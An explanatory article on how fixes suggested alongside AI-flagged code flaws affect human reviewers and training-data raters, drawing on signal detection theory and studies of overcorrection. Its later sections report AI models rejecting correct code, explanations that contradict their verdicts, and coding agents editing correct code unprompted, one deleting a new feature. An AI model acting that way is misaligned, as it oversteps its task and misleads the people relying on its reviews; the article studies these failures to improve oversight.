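# Suggested Fixes Attached to AI-Flagged Flaws: Effects on Human Review

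## Flagged flaws, suggested fixes and the reviewer's two judgments

A flag is a claim by a software tool or an AI model that a piece of work contains a flaw, and a suggested fix is a concrete correction offered with the flag. The two appear together mostly in programming, where a tool comments on a few lines of code and puts replacement lines underneath, though AI models flag and correct prose in the same way. The reviewer has to decide whether the flaw is real and whether the correction is right, and often answers both questions with one click.

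### Code review and its automated helpers

In code review, someone other than the author checks a piece of code, usually before it joins the codebase, the body of code that a team shares. In the process described in Google's book on software engineering, the author uploads a patch (a set of changes to particular lines) with a description, and the review tool displays it as a diff, which compares the old lines with the new. Reviewers read the diff and post comments. The author revises the patch and uploads it again, perhaps several times, until a reviewer marks it "looks good to me" and the author can commit it to the codebase. On GitHub, a site where many software projects keep their code, this happens in a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge changes from one branch, or parallel version of the code, into another. Each pull request collects the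 discussion, the diff and the results of automated checks.

The most familiar automated check is the test suite, a set of tests that each run the code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes two other checks used at Meta. Builds confirm that the code compiles, and linters look for likely errors and breaches of style. Linters are static analysers, which examine source code without running it. Google lists tests that never run and arithmetic that will overflow among the problems static analysers can find.

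Static analysers offered fixes with their flags well before language models did. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* reports that by January 2018 authors were applying about 3,000 automated fixes a day. The author and the reviewer both saw the analyser's fix in the review tool, and the reviewer could press a "Please fix" button. An AI reviewer does the same job without a fixed list of patterns. GitHub's Copilot code review usually comments within 30 seconds of a request, often with changes ready to apply. Its reviews do not count towards a project's required approvals unless the project configures it to approve.

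AI reviewers usually suggest a fix when they flag a flaw. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, classified review comments from 300 open-source projects. On human-written code, 87.7% of AI comments named a weakness and proposed an improvement without asking a question, compared with 31.3% of human comments. Human reviewers asked far more questions. Cursor's reviewer was an exception among the AI products, with 86.4% of its comments naming a weakness without proposing an improvement.

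### Raters, whose verdicts train models

People also review code to produce training data for AI models. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers pay raters to judge a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict which answers people rate highly, and the developer trains the AI model towards answers that the reward model scores well. Because raters miss errors, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic model to help raters by commenting on flaws in another model's code. They warned that bugs the critic invented could lead people into mistakes they might otherwise have avoided.

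A wrongly confirmed flaw can have wider effects when raters are producing training data than it does in a pull request. A programmer who accepts a spurious flag, one on work that is in fact correct, spoils one program at worst. When a rater accepts one, a correct answer enters the training data as faulty, and the reward model learns a little of the mistake. The harm is probably greater if the errors lean one way, as when one kind of spurious flag regularly persuades people, because scattered errors would partly cancel out.

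*EnGRICH* (2026) trains reward models partly on preferences that human annotators explained in writing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) includes a small set of AI-written critiques labeled by hand. A critique counts as correct if it accurately identifies issues in the response, so the label covers whether the flaw is real but not any suggested fix.

### One rule, four outcomes

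Suppose a shop gives free shipping on orders of 50 dollars or more, and its test suite includes orders of 40, 50 and 60 dollars. The shop should charge for shipping only on the 40-dollar order.

| Code under review: free if the order is | Suggested fix: free if the order is | The flag | The fix | Tests after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than 50 | 50 or more | real flaw | right | all pass |
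| more than 50 | more than 49 | real flaw | deceptive | all pass |
| 50 or more | more than 50 | spurious | harmful | the 50-dollar test fails |
| 50 or more | not less than 50 | spurious | harmless | all pass |

If orders of 50 dollars or more should ship free, code that requires "more than 50" wrongly charges shipping on an order of exactly 50 dollars, so a flag on that line is correct. If the suggested fix is "50 or more", a reviewer who accepts it is right about both the flaw and the fix.

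If the flawed code and the true flag stay the same but the suggested fix is "more than 49", the 40-dollar order still pays, the other two go free, and every test passes. However, an order of 49.50 also goes free, which breaks the rule. This is a deceptive fix, one that looks right and may pass the available tests but is wrong. A reviewer who accepts it has correctly confirmed one flaw but let in another, and the passing tests make the mistake easy to miss.

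Suppose instead that the code correctly required "50 or more" from the start and an AI model flagged it anyway. If the suggested fix is "more than 50", accepting it introduces the bug from the first example, although the 50-dollar test will fail as soon as someone applies the edit. If the fix is "not less than 50", the same orders qualify as before, but the reviewer has still agreed that correct code was flawed. That hardly matters to a shop, but for a rater whose verdict goes into a training set, it is the same error as accepting the harmful edit.

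The tests catch one of the two bad fixes, and only because one test checks the 50-dollar boundary. Without that test, every version of the code in the table passes.

Researchers who build automatic repair tools call a patch that passes all its tests plausible. *Decided or Open?* (2026), a paper on comparing such tools, explains that they avoid a stronger word because tests cover only part of what a program does, so a failed test shows a patch to be wrong but a pass shows little. The number of plausible patches found to be wrong depends on how strict the further testing is. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports an audit of 877 plausible patches that three systems wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. Running all the developers' available tests showed that 68 of them, about 8%, were wrong. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does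 an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, counted 2,682 failures among 14,446 passing patches, or 18.6%, under a tougher test suite that other researchers had generated partly with a language model. Some of those tougher tests require behaviour that the issue never asked for, so the higher figure may overstate the problem. The patches in both studies also tried to resolve whole issues, which are bigger jobs than the small edits that usually come with a flag. Still, the results suggest that plausible but wrong fixes are not rare.

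Sometimes reviewers can't tell whether a fix is right. In the same audit, researchers manually inspected 77 patches that behaved differently from the official fix. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and were uncertain about the other 51.

Acceptance rates, the share of suggested fixes that people apply, do not distinguish the four cases in the table, because accepting a fix is the same click in each. Google's long-standing measure of analyser quality has the same property by design. Google's chapter on static analysis defines an "effective false positive" as an issue on which developers took no positive action. For example, one analyser flags a Java call named "contains" because the programmer may have meant to look up a key. If the programmer meant to look up a value, the flag is wrong, but switching to the clearer name "containsValue" improves the code, so the case does not count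 against the tool. This is a sensible way to decide whether an analyser is worth keeping, but it cannot show whether people recognise a wrong flag. By the letter of the definition, an accepted harmful fix would not count as an effective false positive either.

A developer who rejects a suggested fix may still agree that the code has a flaw. Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 AI suggestions that developers had not adopted and sorted them by reason. In 24.0% of cases the developer had applied a different fix, which suggests they agreed that something needed changing. In 16.4% the suggestion was unnecessary or the code already handled the matter. In the largest group, 28.7%, the suggestion was incorrect or would have broken the code, which doesn't establish whether the code had a flaw.

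### How a fix appears on screen

The display determines how much of the fix a person sees before responding. The most direct form is the one-click edit. GitHub's *Incorporating feedback in your pull request* describes a "Commit suggestion" button that writes the replacement lines into the pull request, and another that batches several suggestions into a single commit. Anyone with write access to the project can press them. Both buttons act only on the edit, so a person who thinks the flaw is real but the fix is wrong has to reply in words or write a different fix.

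An edit can also be partly or wholly hidden. In the Meta system that Maddila and colleagues describe, a human reviewer flags the flaw and a model supplies only the fix. Small edits appear in full under the comment, while larger ones are shortened, with the rest available in a dialog. A reviewer who disapproves of a fix collapses it for other engineers too.

One flag may come with several suggested fixes. OASIS's *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0* (2019), a standard format for the output of static analysers, gives each result a list of proposed fixes, which may be empty or hold more than one. It seems easy for a reviewer who sees three fixes to ask which is best before asking whether the code needs any of them.

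A suggested fix may also be a sentence. In one example from McAleese and colleagues, a function should open files only inside a particular directory, and the model's answer checks this by comparing the beginnings of the file and directory paths. The critic's comment points out that an attacker could get around this check with a similarly named directory, and recommends a different Python function for the comparison. The rater has no edited code to run and must work out whether the recommended function would fix the flaw.

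In a newer arrangement, an AI agent writes the fix only after a person asks for it. In May 2026, GitHub's *Easily apply Copilot code review feedback with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced a "Fix with Copilot" button, which hands a review comment to the agent. The agent makes the change in the same pull request or a new one, and it can handle a selected batch of comments together. The person clicking may have no finished edit to inspect, so they are mostly judging whether the comment deserves action, and any check of the code comes later.

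The reviewer and the code's author can also split the work. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which the reviewer approves an AI-written repair and the author then receives it as a formal suggestion. The author still decides whether to apply the repair, but it arrives with a colleague's approval, and the proposal does not specify which of them should check whether the flaw was real.

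### What a clean test would compare

Three possible effects of suggested fixes need evidence. A fix may make a real flaw easier to confirm, because it gives the reviewer something definite to check. It may also lead reviewers to accept spurious flags. And it may change the task, so that reviewers approve edits instead of judging the work. At the extreme, they rubber-stamp the fix, approving it without judging whether the flaw is real or the fix is correct.

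To separate these effects, an experimenter needs to show the same flags with and without fixes, and some of the flags must be spurious. If every flag is true, a reviewer who confirms everything gets a perfect score. Suppose adding fixes raised the share of real flaws that reviewers confirm from 60% to 80%. The fixes would seem to help, but if the share of spurious flags confirmed also rose, from 20% to 40%, reviewers would be no better at telling the two apart. Psychologists would say that the reviewers' sensitivity had stayed the same and their threshold for saying yes had dropped.

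The fixes need to vary in quality, just as the flags do. Some fixes for real flaws should be deceptive, and those attached to spurious flags should include both harmful and harmless ones. The experimenter also has to ask reviewers about the flaw separately from the fix. Many studies compare people who receive both flags and fixes with people who receive neither, which measures the combined effect but not what the fixes added.

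The experiment by Shen and colleagues is a useful model of the design, although it uses AI models as reviewers and varies how much effort they spend. Each of three models judged the same 90 patches at low, medium and high effort, so every patch served as its own control. The sample included both correct and wrong patches, which let the researchers count false success (accepting a wrong patch) separately from false alarm (rejecting a correct one). People would remember a patch they had already seen, so a study of human reviewers has to give the two versions of a flag to different people.

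It is hard to establish which flags are true. Shen and colleagues rechecked their 90 labels after collecting the data and changed eleven. Seven patches had failed only because a test required a detail of the official fix that was not in the issue, and three that had passed every test were wrong. Planting flaws avoids part of this problem. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into AI-written code and record an explanation of each, so they knew in advance what a good reviewer should find. Studying spurious flags requires code known to be correct, which planting bugs does not provide.

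## Why a suggested fix could help or mislead

A tool that suggests a fix as well as flagging a flaw takes over another part of the reviewer's work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that can be automated into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Flagging a flaw is part of the analysis stage, while suggesting a fix moves the tool into selecting an action. GitHub's "Commit suggestion" button then carries the action out.

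Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. A reviewer who receives only a flag has to think of a repair, and in trying to do so will often discover whether the flaw is real. A reviewer who receives a finished edit can skip that step. This may do no harm if the reviewer puts the saved effort into checking, but it could do a lot of harm if the reviewer accepts the edit without checking. Experiments with pilots have directly compared help at these two stages.

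### A claim the reviewer can test

Flags are often vague. If a comment on the code for the shop that ships free on orders of 50 dollars or more reads "this condition may mishandle edge cases," the reviewer has to guess which cases. A fix that replaces "more than 50" with "50 or more" narrows the claim to orders of exactly 50 dollars. The reviewer can test such an order on both versions and see that only the original charges for shipping.

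The original code and the suggested fix give different results for the 50-dollar order whether the fix corrects a flaw or breaks correct code. Running both versions shows that the edit changes something, but the reviewer needs the shop's rule to know which version is correct. If the versions give the same result for every order, either the flag was spurious or the fix missed the flaw. So a concrete fix mostly helps reviewers who already know what the code should do.

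*Show Me Why It's Correct* (2025), which presents a tool for comparing patches as they run, reports that developers don't fully trust a patch just because it passes the tests, and that they expect to see how the program behaves. *User-Centric Deployment of Automated Program Repair at Bloomberg* (2023) reports that lack of clarity was the main reason engineers there gave for ignoring a fix or writing their own.

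If fixes help by making the flaw concrete, they should improve judgment most when the flag is vague and add little when it already names the failing input, as in "an order of exactly 50 dollars pays shipping". If they helped just as much with precise flags, the gain would need another explanation.

### When checking is worth the effort

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that it is a strategic choice, though not always a conscious one. People weigh the effort of checking against what a right answer is worth to them, and skip the check when it takes too much effort. Researchers have often attributed over-reliance to misplaced trust or mental habits instead.

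Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, built a simulation in which users solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. If we leave aside answers that are partly right, it follows from Biswas's equations that verifying beats accepting when

w × e × s > k

Here w is the user's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong, e is the chance that the user would spot the error, and s is the chance that the user would then get the right answer unaided. The effort of checking, k, is expressed as a fraction of the value of a right answer.

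A suggested fix could encourage or discourage checking, as these invented numbers show. Suppose a reviewer thinks 30% of a tool's flags are spurious, would spot 80% of those by checking, and would then reach the right verdict 90% of the time. The expected benefit of checking is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.22, so checking isn't worthwhile if the effort is 0.3 on the same scale. If a fix lets the reviewer run two versions instead of reasoning through the code, the effort might fall to 0.1, which makes checking worthwhile. But a polished fix may also make the flag look more credible. If the reviewer now expects only 10% of flags to be spurious, the expected benefit drops to about 0.07, and even the easier check isn't worthwhile. A fix therefore encourages checking only if it reduces the effort by a larger proportion than it reduces the reviewer's doubts.

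Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes, in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, helped by a simulated AI that was usually set to be 80% accurate. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze, which is roughly the difference between a bare flag and a flag with a fix. On small and medium mazes, seeing the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. The same path written out in words ("left, up, right") did no better than the bare answer, probably because following it was nearly as much work as solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for a correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

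Errors were easier to spot in the mazes than in code review, where a deceptive fix has no obvious sign that it is wrong. Whenever the simulated AI was wrong, its path ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the error. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong answer.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argued more broadly that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They tabulated 29 results from earlier studies and judged that the explanations allowed verification in five. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI did alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such gain, and in three the gain also appeared when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Fok and Weld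 made these judgments knowing how the studies had turned out, so the table is more an illustration of their theory than a test of it.

They also pointed out that verification can be one-sided. A legal path proves that a maze has a way out, but an illegal path doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, if a fix removes the charge from a wrongly charged order, the flaw was real, but a failed fix doesn't show whether the flaw was real. Someone who sees that "more than 49" is a bad fix still has to work out whether "more than 50" was a flaw.

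The cost-benefit account predicts that reviewers who receive fixes will run more code and make fewer mistakes, especially on difficult flags and when much depends on the answer. Evidence that people skip checks that matter and take only seconds would count against it. The limited evidence from programming fits so far. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) describes an editor that makes a program's running values easy to see. All six failures to judge AI-written code correctly came from the group without that display, and they included people who trusted the code too little and people who trusted it too much.

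Skipping checks can also reinforce itself. Biswas's simulated users learn the truth about the AI only when they verify. Accepting without checking gives them a noisier and more favourable impression, so a reviewer who stops checking is unlikely to find out that this was a mistake. Colleagues could strengthen the effect. In one set of runs, seeing neighbours accept answers unchecked made accepting more attractive, and Biswas's measure of over-reliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Biswas built this feedback into the model, so the runs show what would happen in a team that behaved this way, but not whether real teams do.

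### An easy yes

Accepting a suggested fix takes one click, while rejecting it means writing a reply and perhaps defending it. An unsure reviewer may accept simply to be done. The fix then works as a default, the option a person ends up with by making the least effort.

Convenience is a benefit when the fix is right. The Bloomberg engineers preferred patches to text warnings in 89% of cases, and one called a fix "great as a code suggestion to click and accept". This is good evidence that people like the format, but it doesn't show how carefully they judged the flaw.

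An experimenter could test for a default effect by keeping the flag and the fix the same and changing only how reviewers respond. One group could get a "not a flaw" button as prominent as the accept button, or have to type the edit in by hand. If acceptance fell, some reviewers had been accepting the fix because it was easy. If acceptance didn't change, reviewers had probably found the fix persuasive. Fast approval is weaker evidence of a default effect, because a person can properly approve a corrected typo in two seconds.

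### A second thing to check

A fix also gives the reviewer a second thing to judge, and that judgment can affect whether they believe the flaw is real. A reviewer who sees that "more than 49" breaks the shipping rule may dismiss the whole comment and leave the original bug in place. Fok and Weld describe the same problem with explanations, where an AI can be right for the wrong reason and people who notice the bad reason may reject the right answer.

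Bad fixes can also waste time. *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (2020) found that developers with candidate patches did better than developers without them on two debugging tasks and worse on two others. In the tasks that went badly, the patches were either meaningless or scattered across different parts of the code, and the researchers suspected this was the cause.

Extra claims may also make a judge more suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five AI models, which judged an assistant's recommendations on 19 tasks, such as choosing a cheap restaurant with good food and service. The assistant gave either its answer alone or its answer with an account of how it had checked each requirement. The evidence needed to catch every planted error was always on the screen, and the models caught at least 99% of the errors with or without an account.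 However, as the accounts grew more detailed, the models rejected more of the correct recommendations. In the most affected model, wrong rejections rose from 58% to 96%, while two Anthropic models barely changed.

The models made some of the wrong rejections because they couldn't always tell which restaurant a review was about. Labeling the reviews sharply reduced wrong rejections but didn't eliminate them. People may not react as these models did, and an account of past checking is different from a suggested fix. Still, the result makes it plausible that a fix with many parts, some hard to confirm, could lead people to reject a correct flag.

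If reviewers judge a flaw and its suggested fix together, fewer of them will confirm a real flaw when the fix is wrong than when it is right.

### One repair in view

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or idea one meets. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a research survey, describes developers who adjust their initial solutions too little, and errors that spread when people build on existing work. Warnings may not help much. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) recounts a case in which a figure of two months strongly affected developers' estimates despite warnings.

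A suggested fix could anchor a reviewer's choice of repair. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where a person must find the exit with the shortest path. An AI names one exit and draws a path to it. The path shows that the exit is reachable, but the person still has to search for shorter routes to the other two. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help. Similarly, a single fix can show that a repair works without showing that it is the best one. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019), most participants submitted one of the patches they received, though few chose the correct one.

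A suggested fix could also narrow the search for other flaws. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviewers who started from an automated review concentrated on the lines it commented on, and they varied less in the types of problems they found in the same program. Flags alone can therefore narrow a reviewer's attention, so a study of fixes has to measure any additional narrowing the fixes cause.

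Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had written about social media with an AI that suggested opinionated text at the cursor, and analysed logs from 1,291 such sessions. Reading and judging the suggestions became a central part of the writing. Suggestions often appeared before writers had finished working out their own ideas, and the writers went on to develop the suggested ones. Topics that came up in the suggestions were much more likely to appear in the essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt fully in control. They were writing, not reviewing, so the parallel is loose, but it suggests that asking reviewers whether a fix influenced them won't tell us much about whether it did.

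A better test would compare the repairs people write after seeing only the flag with those they submit after seeing a suggested fix. If the fix anchors reviewers, the second group's repairs should vary less, and some should be worse. Anchoring can have little effect where a flaw has one obvious repair, as the shipping bug does. Asking reviewers to sketch their own repair before they see the suggested one should also weaken anchoring.

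### Sensitivity and threshold

A suggested fix can lead reviewers to accept more flags by making the flags easier to check or easier to accept with a click. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments made on uncertain evidence, can distinguish these two effects. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems as this kind of judgment.

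Imagine that every flag gives the reviewer some impression of how likely the flaw is to be real. Real flaws tend to give stronger impressions than spurious flags, but the two overlap. The reviewer picks a cut-off and confirms everything above it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions from the two kinds of flag. The threshold, written c, is the position of the cut-off, with zero meaning halfway between the averages and negative values meaning that the reviewer says yes more readily. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

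d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real flaws that the reviewer confirms, and F is the share of spurious flags that the reviewer confirms. Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so Z(50%) is 0, Z(80%) is 0.84 and Z(20%) is −0.84. Z is infinite when a share is exactly 0% or 100%. Researchers avoid this with a small correction, such as adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total.

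Suppose a tool raises 100 flags, of which 70 point to real flaws and 30 are spurious. Without suggested fixes, the reviewer confirms 80% of the real flaws and 20% of the spurious flags.

| | Real flaws confirmed | Spurious flags confirmed | Flags accepted | Share accepted rightly | Correct verdicts out of 100 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags alone | 80% (56) | 20% (6) | 62 | 90% | 80 | 1.68 | 0 |
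| Fixes improve checking | 90% (63) | 10% (3) | 66 | 95% | 90 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Fixes only loosen the threshold | 90% (63) | 34% (10) | 73 | 86% | 83 | 1.68 | −0.44 |
| Fixes loosen the threshold and blur judgment a little | 90% (63) | 40% (12) | 75 | 84% | 81 | 1.53 | −0.51 |

Acceptance rises in every row after the first, whether the fixes have made the reviewer more discerning or only more willing to accept flags. The size of the rise doesn't distinguish the two either. A reviewer with the original sensitivity and a slightly looser threshold would confirm 84% of the real flaws and 24% of the spurious flags, which also comes to 66 acceptances. A company that saw acceptances go from 62 to 66 couldn't tell whether three or seven of the 66 were mistaken without finding out which flags were spurious.

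The table also shows that a looser threshold can help. Because most of the flags are real, the reviewer whose fixes only loosened the threshold gets 83 verdicts right, three more than without fixes. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) uses a signal detection model to make the general point that an ideal judge should accept more readily after an alert and less readily when there is none. The same logic holds for fixes only if flags with a fix are likelier to be real than flags without one. If a tool attaches a fix to every flag, the presence of a fix doesn't help the reviewer judge whether a flag is real.

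Whether to loosen the threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In the example, loosening it catches seven more real flaws but adds about four spurious confirmations. That does more harm than good if a spurious confirmation is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as a missed flaw, as it might be when a rater's verdicts train a model.

Benk and Miller showed that AI help can move people's thresholds without any detectable change in sensitivity. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, either without AI help or with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Compared with no help, thresholds were 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. Participants who could explore the evidence without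 receiving a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as those without help, but they took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for those given a plain recommendation.

A recommendation about a word puzzle is closer to a flag than to a fix, and no group in the experiment received a correction to approve. One result may still apply to code review. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their threshold for accepting a theme was no different, so experienced reviewers may be as easy to sway towards approval as anyone else.

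## How asking for a fix changes what AI models flag

Asking for a fix can change how readily an AI model flags a flaw, as it can for a person. A tool that puts a fix under every flag has to request one from its model, and that request is in the prompt before the model decides whether the code has a flaw. If the request makes the model quicker to find fault, reviewers will receive more false flags, each with a correction attached. Overcorrection is the tendency of AI models to reject or rewrite correct work.

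### One program, three prompts

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) measured overcorrection on more than 700 programming tasks from three benchmarks. HumanEval and MBPP consist of short Python functions with written requirements, and QuixBugs contains small algorithms with known defects. Every task came with a correct program and a buggy one. Five AI models judged whether each program met its requirement, without running it.

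The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no on whether the code meets the requirement. A longer prompt also asked for a brief explanation. The full prompt asked for the verdict and, if it was no, an explanation and corrected code. The table gives the results on HumanEval.

| Model | Correct code rejected: verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix | Buggy code accepted: verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
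|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 4.9% |

The paper treats "meets the requirement" as the positive answer, so it calls a rejected correct program a "false negative". To a reviewer this is a spurious flag, which most people would call a false positive.

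GPT-4o changed the most. With the full prompt, it rejected the four buggy programs it had accepted with the shortest one, but it also rejected 77 more correct programs. The request for an explanation accounted for about two thirds of the increase in wrong rejections, and the request for a fix added another 15 percentage points.

Asking for an explanation had inconsistent effects on the other models. It made Mistral reject less correct code on all three benchmarks and barely changed Gemini's rejection rate. Compared with the explanation prompt, the full prompt raised rejections of correct code by 2 to 30 points on every benchmark for every model except Llama. Llama already rejected about nine in ten correct programs under the explanation prompt, and it rejected somewhat fewer under the full prompt.

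If we count a rejection as confirming a flaw, Gemini's sensitivity (d′) on HumanEval is about 2.0 under both the shortest and the full prompt, while its threshold (c) falls from −0.36 to −0.59. Gemini therefore flagged more of both buggy and correct code under the full prompt but got no better at telling them apart. GPT-4o's d′ fell from roughly 2.6 to 2.1, although the second figure depends on the usual correction for a count of zero.

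The full prompt asked for the verdict first, so a model that followed that order gave its verdict before writing an explanation or a fix. Any effect of the fix request on the verdict would therefore have come from the prospect of further writing. But the comparison doesn't isolate the fix request. The explanation prompt required reasons for either verdict, while the full prompt required further work only after a no, which may have suggested that no was the expected answer. Jin and Chen didn't test a prompt that requested a fix but no explanation.

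The exact rates also vary between experiments. Jin and Chen's earlier paper, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), found that GPT-4o rejected 48%, 78% and 89% of the correct HumanEval programs as the prompts grew longer. The 2026 paper found the same order, but each rate was 16 to 21 points lower. Within the 2026 paper, Claude's rejection rate on HumanEval under the full prompt is 36% in one experiment and 46% in another. That gap is much larger than the two-point difference between Claude's rates under the explanation and full prompts, so I'm unsure of the effect for Claude on HumanEval, though I believe it for GPT-4o and Mistral.

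The 2025 paper also tried prompts that didn't ask for a fix. One asked the model to describe what the program should do, describe what the code does, and compare the two. GPT-4o accepted 85% of the correct HumanEval programs with this prompt, compared with 52% with the short prompt. But the paper tested only correct programs, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100%.

### What the models objected to

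The 2026 paper sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In almost half (48%), the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show the error. In another 14% it invented a requirement, in 13% it claimed an error at a boundary, and in 12% it misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. A model's objection to "50 or more" in the shop's shipping rule would be a boundary complaint, which comes with an obvious-looking fix.

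Some explanations didn't support the model's verdict. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether each explanation agreed with the yes or no it came with. It found 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's own answers, and 93% of them were rejections whose explanations supported accepting the code. Gemini's contradictions were mostly approvals whose explanations described faults in the code.

When models rightly rejected buggy code under the full prompt, they named the right symptom, such as a wrong output, more than 90% of the time. But they named the right kind of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. For example, one program counted a number's digits by removing them one at a time, but stopped when the number reached 12 instead of 0. The model correctly predicted that the count would be wrong but blamed missing logic rather than the incorrect value. A correct flag can therefore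 come with a fix for the wrong cause.

### Newer models

Newer models have superseded all five that Jin and Chen tested. The studies below test several parts of the three-prompt comparison on models from 2026, but none repeats the whole comparison.

Models can overcorrect even when nobody asks them for a fix. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models each accept or reject 2,180 programs, half of them wrong. The models could write and run tests, and nobody asked them for a fix. The three OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct programs. The other seven, including Claude Opus 5.5, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong ones. These were hard cases, since coding agents had submitted the wrong programs as finished. Still, the choice of model can evidently affect the number of spurious flags as much as the choice of prompt did in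 Jin and Chen's experiment.

The wording of the prompt also affects what a model flags. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, studied an AI auditor that flags faulty code without fixing it. Telling the auditor to look for what the visible tests don't cover raised flags on wrong programs by 31 percentage points, but also on correct programs by 21. On scientific code, the auditor had been objecting that a single step of a calculation didn't solve the whole problem. When Dong rewrote the task to ask only for that step, flags on correct code fell from 68.7% to 36.0%, and flags on wrong code fell from 87.7% to 72.8%.

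The closest thing to a controlled test of the fix request comes from coding agents, which edit files directly. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of real bugs that the researchers had already removed by applying the official fix. The agents should have left the code alone, but they made unneeded changes in 35% to 65% of cases. The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models.

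| Instruction | GPT-5.4 mini left correct code alone | Claude Sonnet 4.6 left correct code alone |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 60.5% | 65.0% |
| Edit the code to resolve it | 36.5% | 56.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then address it | 47.5% | 65.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or abstain | 88.5% | 80.5% |

Asking for an edit made both models change more correct code, and the effect was larger in GPT-5.4 mini. Asking them to reproduce the bug didn't help unless the prompt also allowed them to do nothing. More reasoning effort made no significant difference.

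The option to abstain made both models more likely to leave badly patched code alone. In another 150 cases, an earlier patch had made the code look repaired, but it still needed work. When allowed to abstain, GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code alone in 93.6% of these cases, up from 77.3%, and Sonnet did so in 81.3%, up from 70.7%. On ordinary bugs with no earlier patch, both models resolved about as many with the option as without it.

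In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) gave agents five correct pull requests, five times each, and told them to review the changes and fix any problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary code edits in 64% of runs, Sonnet 5.5 in 100% and Fable 5.1 in 80%. In its other five runs, Fable deleted the new feature. When the agents were instead told to fix the findings of a commercial checker, which had found nothing, they changed nothing. Wynter's company sells the checker. Wynter notes that the two groups had different instructions, so the experiment can't show whether the checker or the narrower request stopped the edits. When Haiku and Sonnet were given comments from GitHub's Copilot reviewer, each edited correct code in response in 12 of 15 runs.

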